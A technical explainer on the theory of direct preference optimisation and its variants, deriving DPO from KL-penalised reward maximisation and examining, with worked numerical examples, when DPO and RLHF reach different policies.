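# Theoretical interpretations of direct preference optimisation losses: reinforcement learning and information theory

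## Preference data, reward models and the penalty for leaving the reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that ChatGPT made widely known. RLHF first trains a separate model to predict which responses people like, then trains the language model to score well on it. DPO skips the separate model and adjusts the language model directly, with a loss of the sort used to train a yes-or-no classifier. (A loss is the number that training tries to make small.)

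Later variants of DPO include identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error; Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which uses single responses marked good or bad; and simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which removes the comparison with the original model. Developers have used DPO or its variants to train many well-known models, including Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, judges that these methods perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning but are still widely used because they are much easier to run.

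Researchers have tried to explain each of these losses by relating it to a reinforcement learning problem or a quantity from information theory, which are better understood. With such an explanation, they can predict which policy minimises the loss when data are plentiful, and under which assumptions.

### Policies and preference pairs

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on the prompt x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09 and its log-probability is −2.41. Each further token lowers the log-probability or leaves it unchanged, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones.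 SimPO includes a correction for this.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability. A language model is a policy if one treats the prompt as the situation and the complete response as a single action. Each response then receives one reward and does not affect which prompt comes next. Researchers call this kind of one-step problem a bandit. Part of the theory of DPO instead treats every token as an action, but the basic derivations use whole responses. They involve two policies. The model in training is π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable weights. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts.

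A preference pair (y_w, y_l) consists of two responses to the same prompt, with y_w labelled as the winner and y_l as the loser. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the starting model writes both responses and a human labeller picks the better one. Lambert reports that in most popular datasets for DPO and related methods, a strong AI model judges the responses instead. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their winning responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and their losing ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The mathematics is the same whether the judge is a person or a model. But the choice of model that writes the responses can matter a good deal, because a fixed dataset contains no direct evidence about responses unlike any in it.

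### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to something a model can maximise, one needs an assumption about where the choices come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a hidden reward r(x, y), a single number, and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between two rewards:

P(y_1 beats y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of −2 gives 0.12. So if one response has a reward 2 higher than another, the judge picks it 88 times in 100, and the other 12 choices count as noise.

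The predicted preference between two responses to a prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 2 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 102 and 100, and adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no predictions. Preference data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. DPO's derivation depends on this property, because an otherwise incomputable term is the same for both responses and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

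The model also assumes that preferences are strongly consistent. If A beats B with probability 0.88 and B beats C with probability 0.88, then the gap between A and C is 4, and A must beat C with probability 0.98. Real judges may not be this consistent. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, point to annotators who disagree with one another and to cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The model cannot reproduce a cycle because it gives each response a single number.

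### Entropy and KL divergence

The other ingredient is a measure of how much a policy has changed. It builds on entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution P is:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) log P(y), where the sum runs over all outcomes y.

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A policy that picks between two responses with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) has an entropy of 0.693 nats. At (0.9, 0.1) the entropy is 0.325 nats, and a policy that always gives the same response has zero entropy.

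Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)).

It is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more probable P makes them than Q does. For P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5) the sum is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or 0.529 − 0.161, which comes to 0.37 nats. KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order matters: with P and Q swapped, the same two distributions give 0.51. (KL divergence belongs to a larger family, the f-divergences, and some variants of DPO use other members of it.)

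The figure of 0.37 is also the difference between the two entropies above, 0.693 − 0.325, because KL(P‖Q) equals the entropy of Q minus the entropy of P when Q is uniform. A penalty for leaving a uniform reference policy therefore has the same effect as a bonus for entropy, and the reading of SimPO as a form of reinforcement learning starts from this equivalence.

### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example responses, and this model becomes π_ref. Two stages follow.

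The first step fits a reward model r_φ, often a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. The loss for each preference pair is −log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)). This is 0.13 when the reward model scores the winner y_w 2 points above the loser y_l, and 2.13 when it scores the winner 2 points below. Minimising the average loss over the dataset is maximum likelihood estimation under the Bradley–Terry model, so it finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

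The second stage trains the policy to maximise

J(π_θ) = E[r_φ(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref),

where E denotes an average over prompts from the dataset and responses that π_θ itself writes, and the KL term is likewise averaged over prompts. The number β, the regularisation strength, sets the price of leaving the reference policy.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 2 and 0, and the reference policy is (0.5, 0.5). The table gives J for three policies at three values of the penalty coefficient.

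| Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 1 | J at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), no change | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.8 | 0.37 | 1.76 | 1.43 | −0.04 |
| (1, 0), always the better response | 2.0 | 0.69 | 1.93 | 1.31 | −1.47 |

When β is small, the best of the three policies is the one that always gives the better response. At β = 1, it is better to keep some probability on the worse response, and at β = 5, keeping the reference model unchanged is best. A simple formula gives the exact best policy for any β, and the derivation of DPO starts from that formula.

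The reward model is only an estimate, trained on certain kinds of text. Rafailov and colleagues say the main reason for penalising departures from the reference model is to keep the policy among responses where the reward model is accurate. The penalty also keeps responses varied, whereas reward alone would favour a single high-scoring answer. The order of the two policies in the KL term matters. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that KL(π_θ‖π_ref) becomes infinite if the trained policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference policy. Language models rarely give a response zero probability, so in practice the penalty is large but finite. If a policy raises a response's probability from one in a million to one in two, that response alone contributes 6.6 nats. The penalty therefore discourages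 degenerate text that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

Most of the computational demand of RLHF comes from the second stage. The policy must generate new responses throughout training, and the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a model that predicts future reward.

### Three losses to explain

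DPO, KTO and SimPO need neither a reward model nor fresh responses during training. To compare their losses, let h(y) = log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the log-ratio, which is positive if training has made y more probable. Let a(y) be the average log-probability per token, which is log π_θ(y|x) divided by the number of tokens in y.

| Method | One training example | Loss on that example |
|---|---|---|
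| DPO | a pair (y_w, y_l) | −log σ(β h(y_w) − β h(y_l)) |
| KTO | one response y, marked desirable | λ_D (1 − σ(β (h(y) − z_0))) |
| KTO | one response y, marked undesirable | λ_U (1 − σ(β (z_0 − h(y)))) |
| SimPO | a pair (y_w, y_l) | −log σ(β a(y_w) − β a(y_l) − γ) |

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines z_0 as the KL divergence between the trained and the reference policy, and uses λ_D and λ_U to weight desirable and undesirable examples. In *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), γ is the target margin by which the winner's score should exceed the loser's. SimPO's β only scales the scores. It cannot penalise leaving a reference policy, because the loss does not contain one.

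An invented example shows how differently the losses can treat the same change in a model. Training raises the log-probability of a 100-token winner from −120 under the reference policy to −115, and lowers that of a 50-token loser from −55 to −60. DPO uses the changes relative to the reference policy, so the log-ratios are +5 and −5, and with β = 0.1 its loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. KTO uses the same log-ratios. With the same β, both weights at 1 and z_0 at 1, its losses on the winner and loser are 0.40 and 0.35, down from 0.50 each at the start. SimPO instead compares the current policy's average log-probabilities per token, which are −1.15 for the winner and −1.20 for the loser. With β = 2 and γ = 1, its loss falls only from 1.46 to 1.24, because the winner's lead multiplied by β is 0.1, well short of the target margin of 1.

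The DPO loss contains no expected reward and no explicit KL penalty, yet its inventors present it as a solution to the RLHF problem. KTO does contain a KL divergence, but inside the logistic function, where it acts as a threshold. SimPO has no reference policy and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Meng and colleagues report that the trained model stays close to its starting point anyway, and attribute this to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models.

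### Three kinds of claim

Statements that a loss "is really" reinforcement learning, or "is really" a divergence, can mean quite different things.

A same-optimum claim says that the policy which minimises the loss also solves a stated reinforcement learning problem. Rafailov and colleagues make this claim when they write that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". Ethayarajh and colleagues say only that DPO recovers the RLHF optimum "under certain conditions". Proofs of this type usually concern the population optimum, the policy that minimises the loss given unlimited data, and a tabular policy class, in which one can set the probability of every response freely. A real network trained on a finite dataset meets neither condition. Two losses with the same optimum can also behave differently during training, or when training stops early.

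An estimation claim is a claim that a loss, or some term in it, equals, approximates or bounds an information quantity such as a KL divergence or a mutual information (how much knowing one variable tells about another). In ordinary fine-tuning on example responses, the loss is the average of −log π_θ(y|x) over the examples, and with unlimited data this equals KL(data‖π_θ) plus the entropy of the data. For data distributed as (0.9, 0.1) and a model at (0.5, 0.5), the loss is 0.693, of which 0.368 is the divergence and 0.325 is the entropy. Training cannot change the entropy of the data, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount. Few cases are this exact. KTO's z_0 is defined as a KL divergence, but computing it would require sampling from the policy, so Ethayarajh and colleagues substitute an average over prompts paired with other prompts' responses, and they acknowledge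 that this estimate is biased. When the claim is a bound, its direction and tightness also matter, because reducing a lower bound on a divergence need not reduce the divergence.

A rewriting claim is weaker than either. It is the claim that a loss or its gradient (the direction in which training moves the model's parameters) can be put into a form familiar from reinforcement learning or information theory. Wang and colleagues express pretraining, fine-tuning, PPO and DPO as one formula, in which each method pushes up the log-probability of a response with some weight. For fine-tuning the weight is always 1. For REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, it is the reward. For DPO it is β σ(β h(y_l) − β h(y_w)) on the winner and minus that on the loser, so about +0.027 and −0.027 for the pair above. The common form makes the methods easy to compare. But by the chain rule, any differentiable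 loss that depends on the policy only through log-probabilities has a gradient of this form, whether or not its minimum has anything to do with maximising a reward. DPO's weights change as the policy changes, and its responses come from a fixed dataset instead of from the policy, so the resemblance to a policy gradient does not by itself establish that DPO and RLHF share an optimum.

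## DPO derived from reward maximisation with a KL penalty

The derivation of DPO starts from the second stage of RLHF, which has an exact solution for any reward function. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange this solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substitute it into the Bradley–Terry model. Under certain assumptions, this proves that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with the true reward.

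In a small example that can illustrate every step, β is 1 and a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it favours the worst response.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, the task is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), subject to Σ π(y) = 1.

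A Lagrange multiplier μ handles the constraint. One adds μ(1 − Σ π(y)) to the objective and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β − μ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) times a factor that is the same for every response. The probabilities must add to one, so this factor is 1/Z(x), and the optimal policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

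Z(x) is the partition function. The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum.

In the example, the exponential factors are 1, e and e². Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which add up to Z = 2.793. Dividing by Z gives π* = (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). With β = 5 the optimal policy is (0.43, 0.31, 0.26), still close to the reference, and with β = 0.1 it puts more than 99.99% of the probability on C.

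At the optimum, r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value, β log Z(x), for every response. In the example this value is 1.027, which is 0 + 1.027 for A, 1 + 0.027 for B and 2 − 0.973 for C. If one response had a higher value than the others, moving a little probability to it would improve the objective.

This step assumes a tabular policy class, which no real network provides. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines what DPO estimates without that assumption. The step also requires β to be above zero and the reference policy to give every response a positive probability. If π_ref(y) were zero, π*(y) would be zero too, however high the reward.

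The formula is older than DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues cite a 2007 paper on robot control among its sources. The formula does not immediately give a practical algorithm, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

### RLHF as Bayesian inference

Rafailov and colleagues derive the same formula without a multiplier, by rewriting the objective in terms of π*:

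J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on π, so maximising J is the same as minimising the KL divergence from π to π*, which is zero only when the two are equal. The penalty in the RLHF objective is a different KL divergence, which measures the distance from π_ref. The table shows both divergences for four policies in the example.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from π_ref | J | KL from π* |
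|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the reference | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), the optimum | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1), always C | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

In each row, the last two columns add up to log Z = 1.03.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this identity as Bayesian updating. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. They introduce a yes-or-no variable O, meaning "this output is optimal", and define its probability given y as exp(r(y)). They set β to 1 and require rewards of zero or less, since a probability cannot exceed one. Neither restriction matters much. Subtracting 2 from each reward in the example makes every reward zero or less and gives likelihoods of 0.135, 0.368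 and 1. Multiplying these by the prior and normalising gives (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) again. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof for general β.

Training a network to approximate the posterior is then variational inference, a standard method that searches a family of distributions for the member closest to a posterior. The RLHF objective is the evidence lower bound, the quantity usually maximised in such a search. It is at most log p(O = 1), with equality only when π_θ matches the posterior. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. With β = 5, the reward favours C over A by a factor of 1.5, and with β = 0.1 by a factor of 485 million. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update.

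The identity holds for every policy, so it is stronger than a claim that the two objectives share an optimum. But the evidence is only stipulated, because nobody observes O. The same construction can turn any reward function with an upper bound into a likelihood.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that reward maximisation without the KL penalty produces degenerate text, whereas generative distributional control gives results comparable to RLHF even though it minimises the KL divergence in the opposite order and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. This is a good reason to think the target distribution matters, but it does not make the reinforcement learning description false, because the KL-penalised reward and the KL divergence that RLHF minimises are equal up to a constant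 and a scale factor. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing hyperparameters and does not explain why expected reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF.

### Recovering the reward from the policy

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

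*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes DPO as the solution of the penalised problem read in reverse. In the example, β log(π*/π_ref) is −1.027 for A, −0.027 for B and 0.973 for C. Someone who knew the two policies but not Z could not recover the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but could recover the differences between them, because the value for B exceeds that for A by exactly 1 and the value for C exceeds that for A by exactly 2.

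For a policy π_θ in training, the implicit reward is β log(π_θ/π_ref). Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives π_θ itself, because the exponential cancels the logarithm and Z equals 1. Every policy is therefore already optimal for its own implicit reward. DPO needs no reinforcement learning stage because, once the implicit reward fits the preferences, the trained network is already the best policy for that reward. Lambert considers this a common point of confusion, since DPO seems to train only a policy but is "learning a reward model at its core".

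Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of the form β log(π/π_ref) can represent every set of preferences. Rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. Each group of such rewards contains exactly one member of this form, the one for which Z(x) = 1. For the rewards (0, 1, 2), that member is (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973). The proof again requires a positive reference policy and a positive β.

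Rafailov and colleagues also use this result to explain why PPO can be unstable. Subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward leaves the optimum unchanged, but omitting it can make the gradient estimates vary widely. PPO users therefore train a separate network to estimate a baseline, or use the score of a human-written response as the baseline. DPO's implicit reward already includes the subtraction.

### From the preference model to the loss

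At this point the derivation needs an assumption about the labels, namely that they follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward r. Substituting the expression for r gives

P(y_1 beats y_2) = σ(β log(π*(y_1|x)/π_ref(y_1|x)) − β log(π*(y_2|x)/π_ref(y_2|x))).

The term β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. In the example, C beats A with probability σ(0.973 + 1.027) = σ(2) = 0.88, and B beats A with probability σ(1) = 0.73. The term also cancels for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry. Rafailov and colleagues give the corresponding loss.

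The optimal policy is unknown, so DPO substitutes π_θ for it and chooses the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The negative log-probability of choosing y_w over y_l is −log σ(β h(y_w) − β h(y_l)), where h = log(π_θ/π_ref). The DPO loss is the average of this quantity over the data.

π* minimises the expected DPO loss because its implicit reward gives the correct win probability for every pair. If y_1 wins a pair with probability p and the model's implicit reward implies a probability of q, the expected loss on that pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p. For C against A, the loss starts at 0.693, when π_θ equals π_ref and q is 0.5. Its minimum is 0.365 rather than zero because the judge prefers A in 12% of comparisons. If q = p on every pair, all the gaps in implicit reward are correct. B is then 1 above A and C is 2 above A, so π_θ is proportional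 to (0.5, 0.3e, 0.2e²), and the only such distribution that adds to one is π*.

This argument assumes enough data to link all the responses to a prompt through comparisons, either directly or in a chain. Ample data on A against B and on B against C would be enough, since the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. If no pair included C, the loss would determine only the ratio of B to A, 1.63 to 1, and the policy could give C any probability below one without changing the loss. If the links exist, how often each pair occurs and which model wrote the responses do not matter, because π* minimises the loss on every pair at once.

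Real datasets cover only a small fraction of possible responses. In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues used six pairs for each of 25,000 prompts, so the network had to generalise to almost all possible responses. They recommend fine-tuning on the winning responses first and using the result as π_ref when the model that produced the dataset's responses is unavailable. This reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the data.

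The remaining assumption is that the DPO loss is minimised exactly. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, stress that DPO has the same target distribution as RLHF but a different objective, so a lower DPO loss need not mean a better policy. The three-response example shows this even with unlimited, equally weighted data on all three pairs. The policy (0.07, 0.33, 0.60) has a DPO loss of 0.556 and an RLHF objective J of 0.98. The policy (0.25, 0.41, 0.34) has a lower loss, 0.545, but also a lower J, 0.95. Even so, π* minimises the loss and maximises J.

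Two experiments suggest that practical training often misses the shared optimum. Zhang and Ranganath fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on preferences from a judge model, then compared its win rates with those of the theoretical target. DPO came close when β was large but fell short when β was small. RLHF fell well short, even when the judge replaced the learned reward model.

In their film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the true reward and plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The two curves would have coincided if both methods had found the optimum for each β, so the gap is evidence about how well each method was optimised, not about the objective. The preference labels violated the Bradley–Terry assumption,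 because the response with the higher classifier score was always labelled as preferred.

Disputes about whether DPO is equivalent to RLHF are usually about one of these assumptions, which is why *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the equivalence conditional.

### The gradient and its weighting

For one preference pair, the gradient of the loss is

−β σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)],

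where r̂ is the implicit reward. Training moves against the gradient, so it increases the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's. The logistic factor is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 once the winner leads by 2, and 0.88 if the winner trails by 2. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore have the most influence.

The weighting also stops the policy at the right place when labels are noisy. Suppose C beats A in 88% of comparisons. At the start, every label has the same weight, so the more numerous labels for C raise it relative to A. When C's implicit reward is 2 higher, each label for C has weight 0.12 and each label for A has weight 0.88. The average push is then 0.88 × 0.12 − 0.12 × 0.88 = 0. In general, the average push is β(p − q), where p is the true probability that C beats A and q is the predicted one,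 so it is zero when the two are equal.

Unlikelihood training, which has no such weights, raises the log-probability of winners and lowers that of losers. When Rafailov and colleagues used it to train a model to summarise Reddit posts, the model wrote a few relevant words and then repeated "when" dozens of times. They attribute this to lowering likelihoods without any constraint.

### The two roles of β

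β entered the derivation as the price of leaving the reference policy. In the finished loss it multiplies the log-ratios inside the logistic function, where it determines how strongly a given change in the policy counts as a preference. Most papers describe it only as a penalty weight. *SP^2DPO* (2026), for example, calls it the coefficient on the KL penalty and proposes a different value for each pair.

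The two roles coincide only because of a convention about noise. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) gives the judge's noise a scale s, so that y_1 wins with probability σ((r(y_1) − r(y_2))/s), and writes λ for the weight of the KL penalty. Repeating the derivation gives the usual DPO loss with β = λ/s. Preference data cannot determine λ and s separately. For example, rewards of (0, 2, 4) with s = 2 produce the same choice probabilities as rewards of (0, 1, 2) with s = 1. But with λ = 1, the optimal policy is (0.04, 0.16, 0.80) for the first set of rewards and (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) for the second. DPO reaches the first policy with β = 0.5 and the second with β = 1, and the labels don't determine which β to use.

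Lowering β in theory allows a larger departure from the reference policy, but it also shrinks the training steps, because β multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov examined this effect by training a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, using plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate and β between 0.0005 and 0.01. The final KL divergence peaked at 0.83 per token for β = 0.002, compared with 0.54 for β = 0.01. With very small β, the model barely changed. The size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%.

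A simple model accounts for this pattern if we assume that training effectively stops once the gradient with respect to the log-ratio gap falls below a tolerance τ. The gradient is initially β/2, so training never starts when β is below 2τ. For larger β, the final gap grows with β until about β = 4.6τ, then shrinks.

Loss values can also be misleading, because the loss depends only on β times the log-ratio gap. Kruzhilov compared a run with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001 to one with β = 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005. The two runs had nearly identical validation losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, differed by about 14 percentage points.

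Kruzhilov's remedy is to subtract log 2 from the loss and divide the result by β. This leaves the minimiser unchanged and removes β as a multiplier of the gradient. The change rescales the objective without improving it. With the learning rate adjusted to match, eight paired runs showed no significant difference in downstream scores.

Most developers would not notice the effect on step size because they train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels the factor β. Kruzhilov calculates that this cancellation holds throughout the usual range of β, from 0.01 to 0.2, and fails only at far smaller values. However, Adam does not make losses at different values of β comparable, so choosing β by the lowest validation loss is unsound with or without Adam.

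## When DPO and RLHF give different policies

The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum assumes a tabular policy class and unlimited comparisons that link all the responses to a prompt. Several papers since 2024 show how far the two methods can diverge without these assumptions. One paper argues that the equivalence also depends on the quality of the reference policy, but its central proof fails when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

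### Policies that cannot represent the reward

In the tabular case, for any set of true reward gaps, there is a policy whose implicit reward matches them. A network with d weights can produce only a d-dimensional family of implicit rewards, and d is far smaller than the number of possible responses. If the true reward lies outside this family, the model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of weights predicts the right win probability for every pair.

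*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* derives what DPO does in this situation. Suppose y_1 beats y_2 with probability p and the model predicts q. Apart from a constant, the expected loss on one comparison is the KL divergence between the outcome probabilities (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q). If the data contain n comparisons of the pair, the divergence counts n times. With plentiful data, DPO therefore picks the implicit reward that minimises

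Σ n(y_1, y_2) KL(p‖q), summed over all pairs of responses.

DPO projects the true reward onto the family of implicit rewards. If the family contains the true reward, the number of times each pair appears in the preference data makes no difference. Otherwise, these counts determine which pairs the policy gets wrong.

The paper's example has one prompt and three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1). The reference policy has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely. Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. Matching the true reward gap requires βθ = 1 for responses 1 and 3, βθ = −2 for responses 2 and 3, and βθ = −0.5 for responses 1 and 2. No value of θ satisfies all three, so the result depends on which comparisons dominate the data. The table shows the extreme cases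 for β = 10, where J is the expected reward minus the KL penalty.

| Training | θ | Policy | Expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all data on responses 1 and 3 | 0.1 | (0.37, 0.30, 0.33) | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| DPO, almost all data on responses 2 and 3 | −0.2 | (0.27, 0.40, 0.33) | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| DPO, almost all data on responses 1 and 2 | −0.05 | (0.32, 0.35, 0.33) | 2.02 | 2.01 |
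| RLHF with the true reward | −0.05 | (0.32, 0.35, 0.33) | 2.02 | 2.01 |

When responses 1 and 3 dominate, DPO makes the best response less likely and leaves the model with a lower expected reward than it had before training. This happens even with unlimited data, correct labels and perfect optimisation. RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot lower the expected reward, because it could always keep θ = 0. When responses 2 and 3 dominate, DPO moves in the right direction but too far, so the KL penalty outweighs the extra reward.

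DPO gets the sign of θ wrong only when the dataset is lopsided, with comparisons of responses 1 and 3 at least about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two pairs. If the reference policy had written the responses, all three pairs would be equally common, and DPO would give θ ≈ −0.04, close to the RLHF answer. But popular preference datasets often contain responses from other models, so their pair frequencies need not be close to those the reference policy would produce.

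### AuxDPO

RLHF copes better with the same restricted policy because it does not need to match every reward gap. When β is large, the optimal policy stays near the reference policy, and one can approximate the RLHF solution by a single step:

θ* ≈ θ_0 + (1/β) F⁻¹ E[r(y) g(y)].

Here θ_0 is the reference policy's parameter, g(y) is the gradient of log π_ref(y), and F is the Fisher information matrix (the average of g gᵀ). All averages are over responses from the reference policy. Two rewards with the same average of r(y) g(y) give the same policy. In the example this average is (r_1 − r_2)/3, so the reward of the third response has no effect on the RLHF step.

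AuxDPO, the paper's proposed remedy, adds an adjustable offset δ(y) to each implicit reward and requires the average of δ(y) g(y) to be zero. The offsets can then account for the part of the reward that has no effect on the RLHF policy. In the example, the requirement is δ_1 = δ_2. Setting θ = −0.05 and the offsets to (1.5, 1.5, 0) gives total rewards of (1, 2, 0), which have exactly the right gaps. The loss therefore reaches its minimum at the RLHF policy for any mix of data that includes at least two of the three pairs.

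In practice the method trains two offsets for every preference pair and replaces the exact requirement with a penalty. If a model has more weights than the dataset has responses, and the gradients g(y) are linearly independent, only zero offsets meet the requirement exactly, and the method reduces to ordinary DPO. The implementation for large models therefore applies the penalty batch by batch and adds a term that stops the offsets from shrinking to zero. The proof that AuxDPO recovers the RLHF policy does not cover this version.

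The experiments nevertheless show sizeable gains. Training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at ranking pairs from the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 32% with AuxDPO and 14% with DPO. For Qwen3 0.6B, accuracy rose by 18% with AuxDPO and fell by 8% with DPO. The Llama model answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro exam questions correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO on the same data. Training on MMLU-Pro questions instead raised the score to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's advantage was also large when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, which is expected if limited capacity is the problem. The baselines were DPO, IPO and another DPO variant, not RLHF, so the experiments do not measure how much of the gap to RLHF AuxDPO closes.

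### Weak reward models and weak policies

RLHF also uses a restricted model, the reward model, which can be weaker than the policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) give the example of an OpenAI system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. They compare the policies that RLHF and DPO reach with unlimited data and exact optimisation, and score each policy by J under the true reward.

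| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes strictly better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good |
| No | No | Either can win |

In the second row, RLHF learns the exact reward and then finds the best available policy for it. In the third, RLHF is limited by its reward model, which DPO doesn't use. In a special case of the last row, the available reward models are exactly the implicit rewards of the available policies. RLHF's first stage then solves the same fitting problem as DPO, and its second stage returns the policy whose implicit reward the first stage learned, so the two methods give the same policy.

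### Reference policies that favour the worse response

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* argues that the derivation of DPO hides a further assumption, namely that the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other. Let δ = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), and let Δr be the true reward gap. The formula for the optimal policy implies

δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β.

If the reference policy strongly favours y_l, δ_ref may be negative enough to make δ* negative. The paper's main theorem is that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if δ_ref > −Δr/β for every pair in the data.

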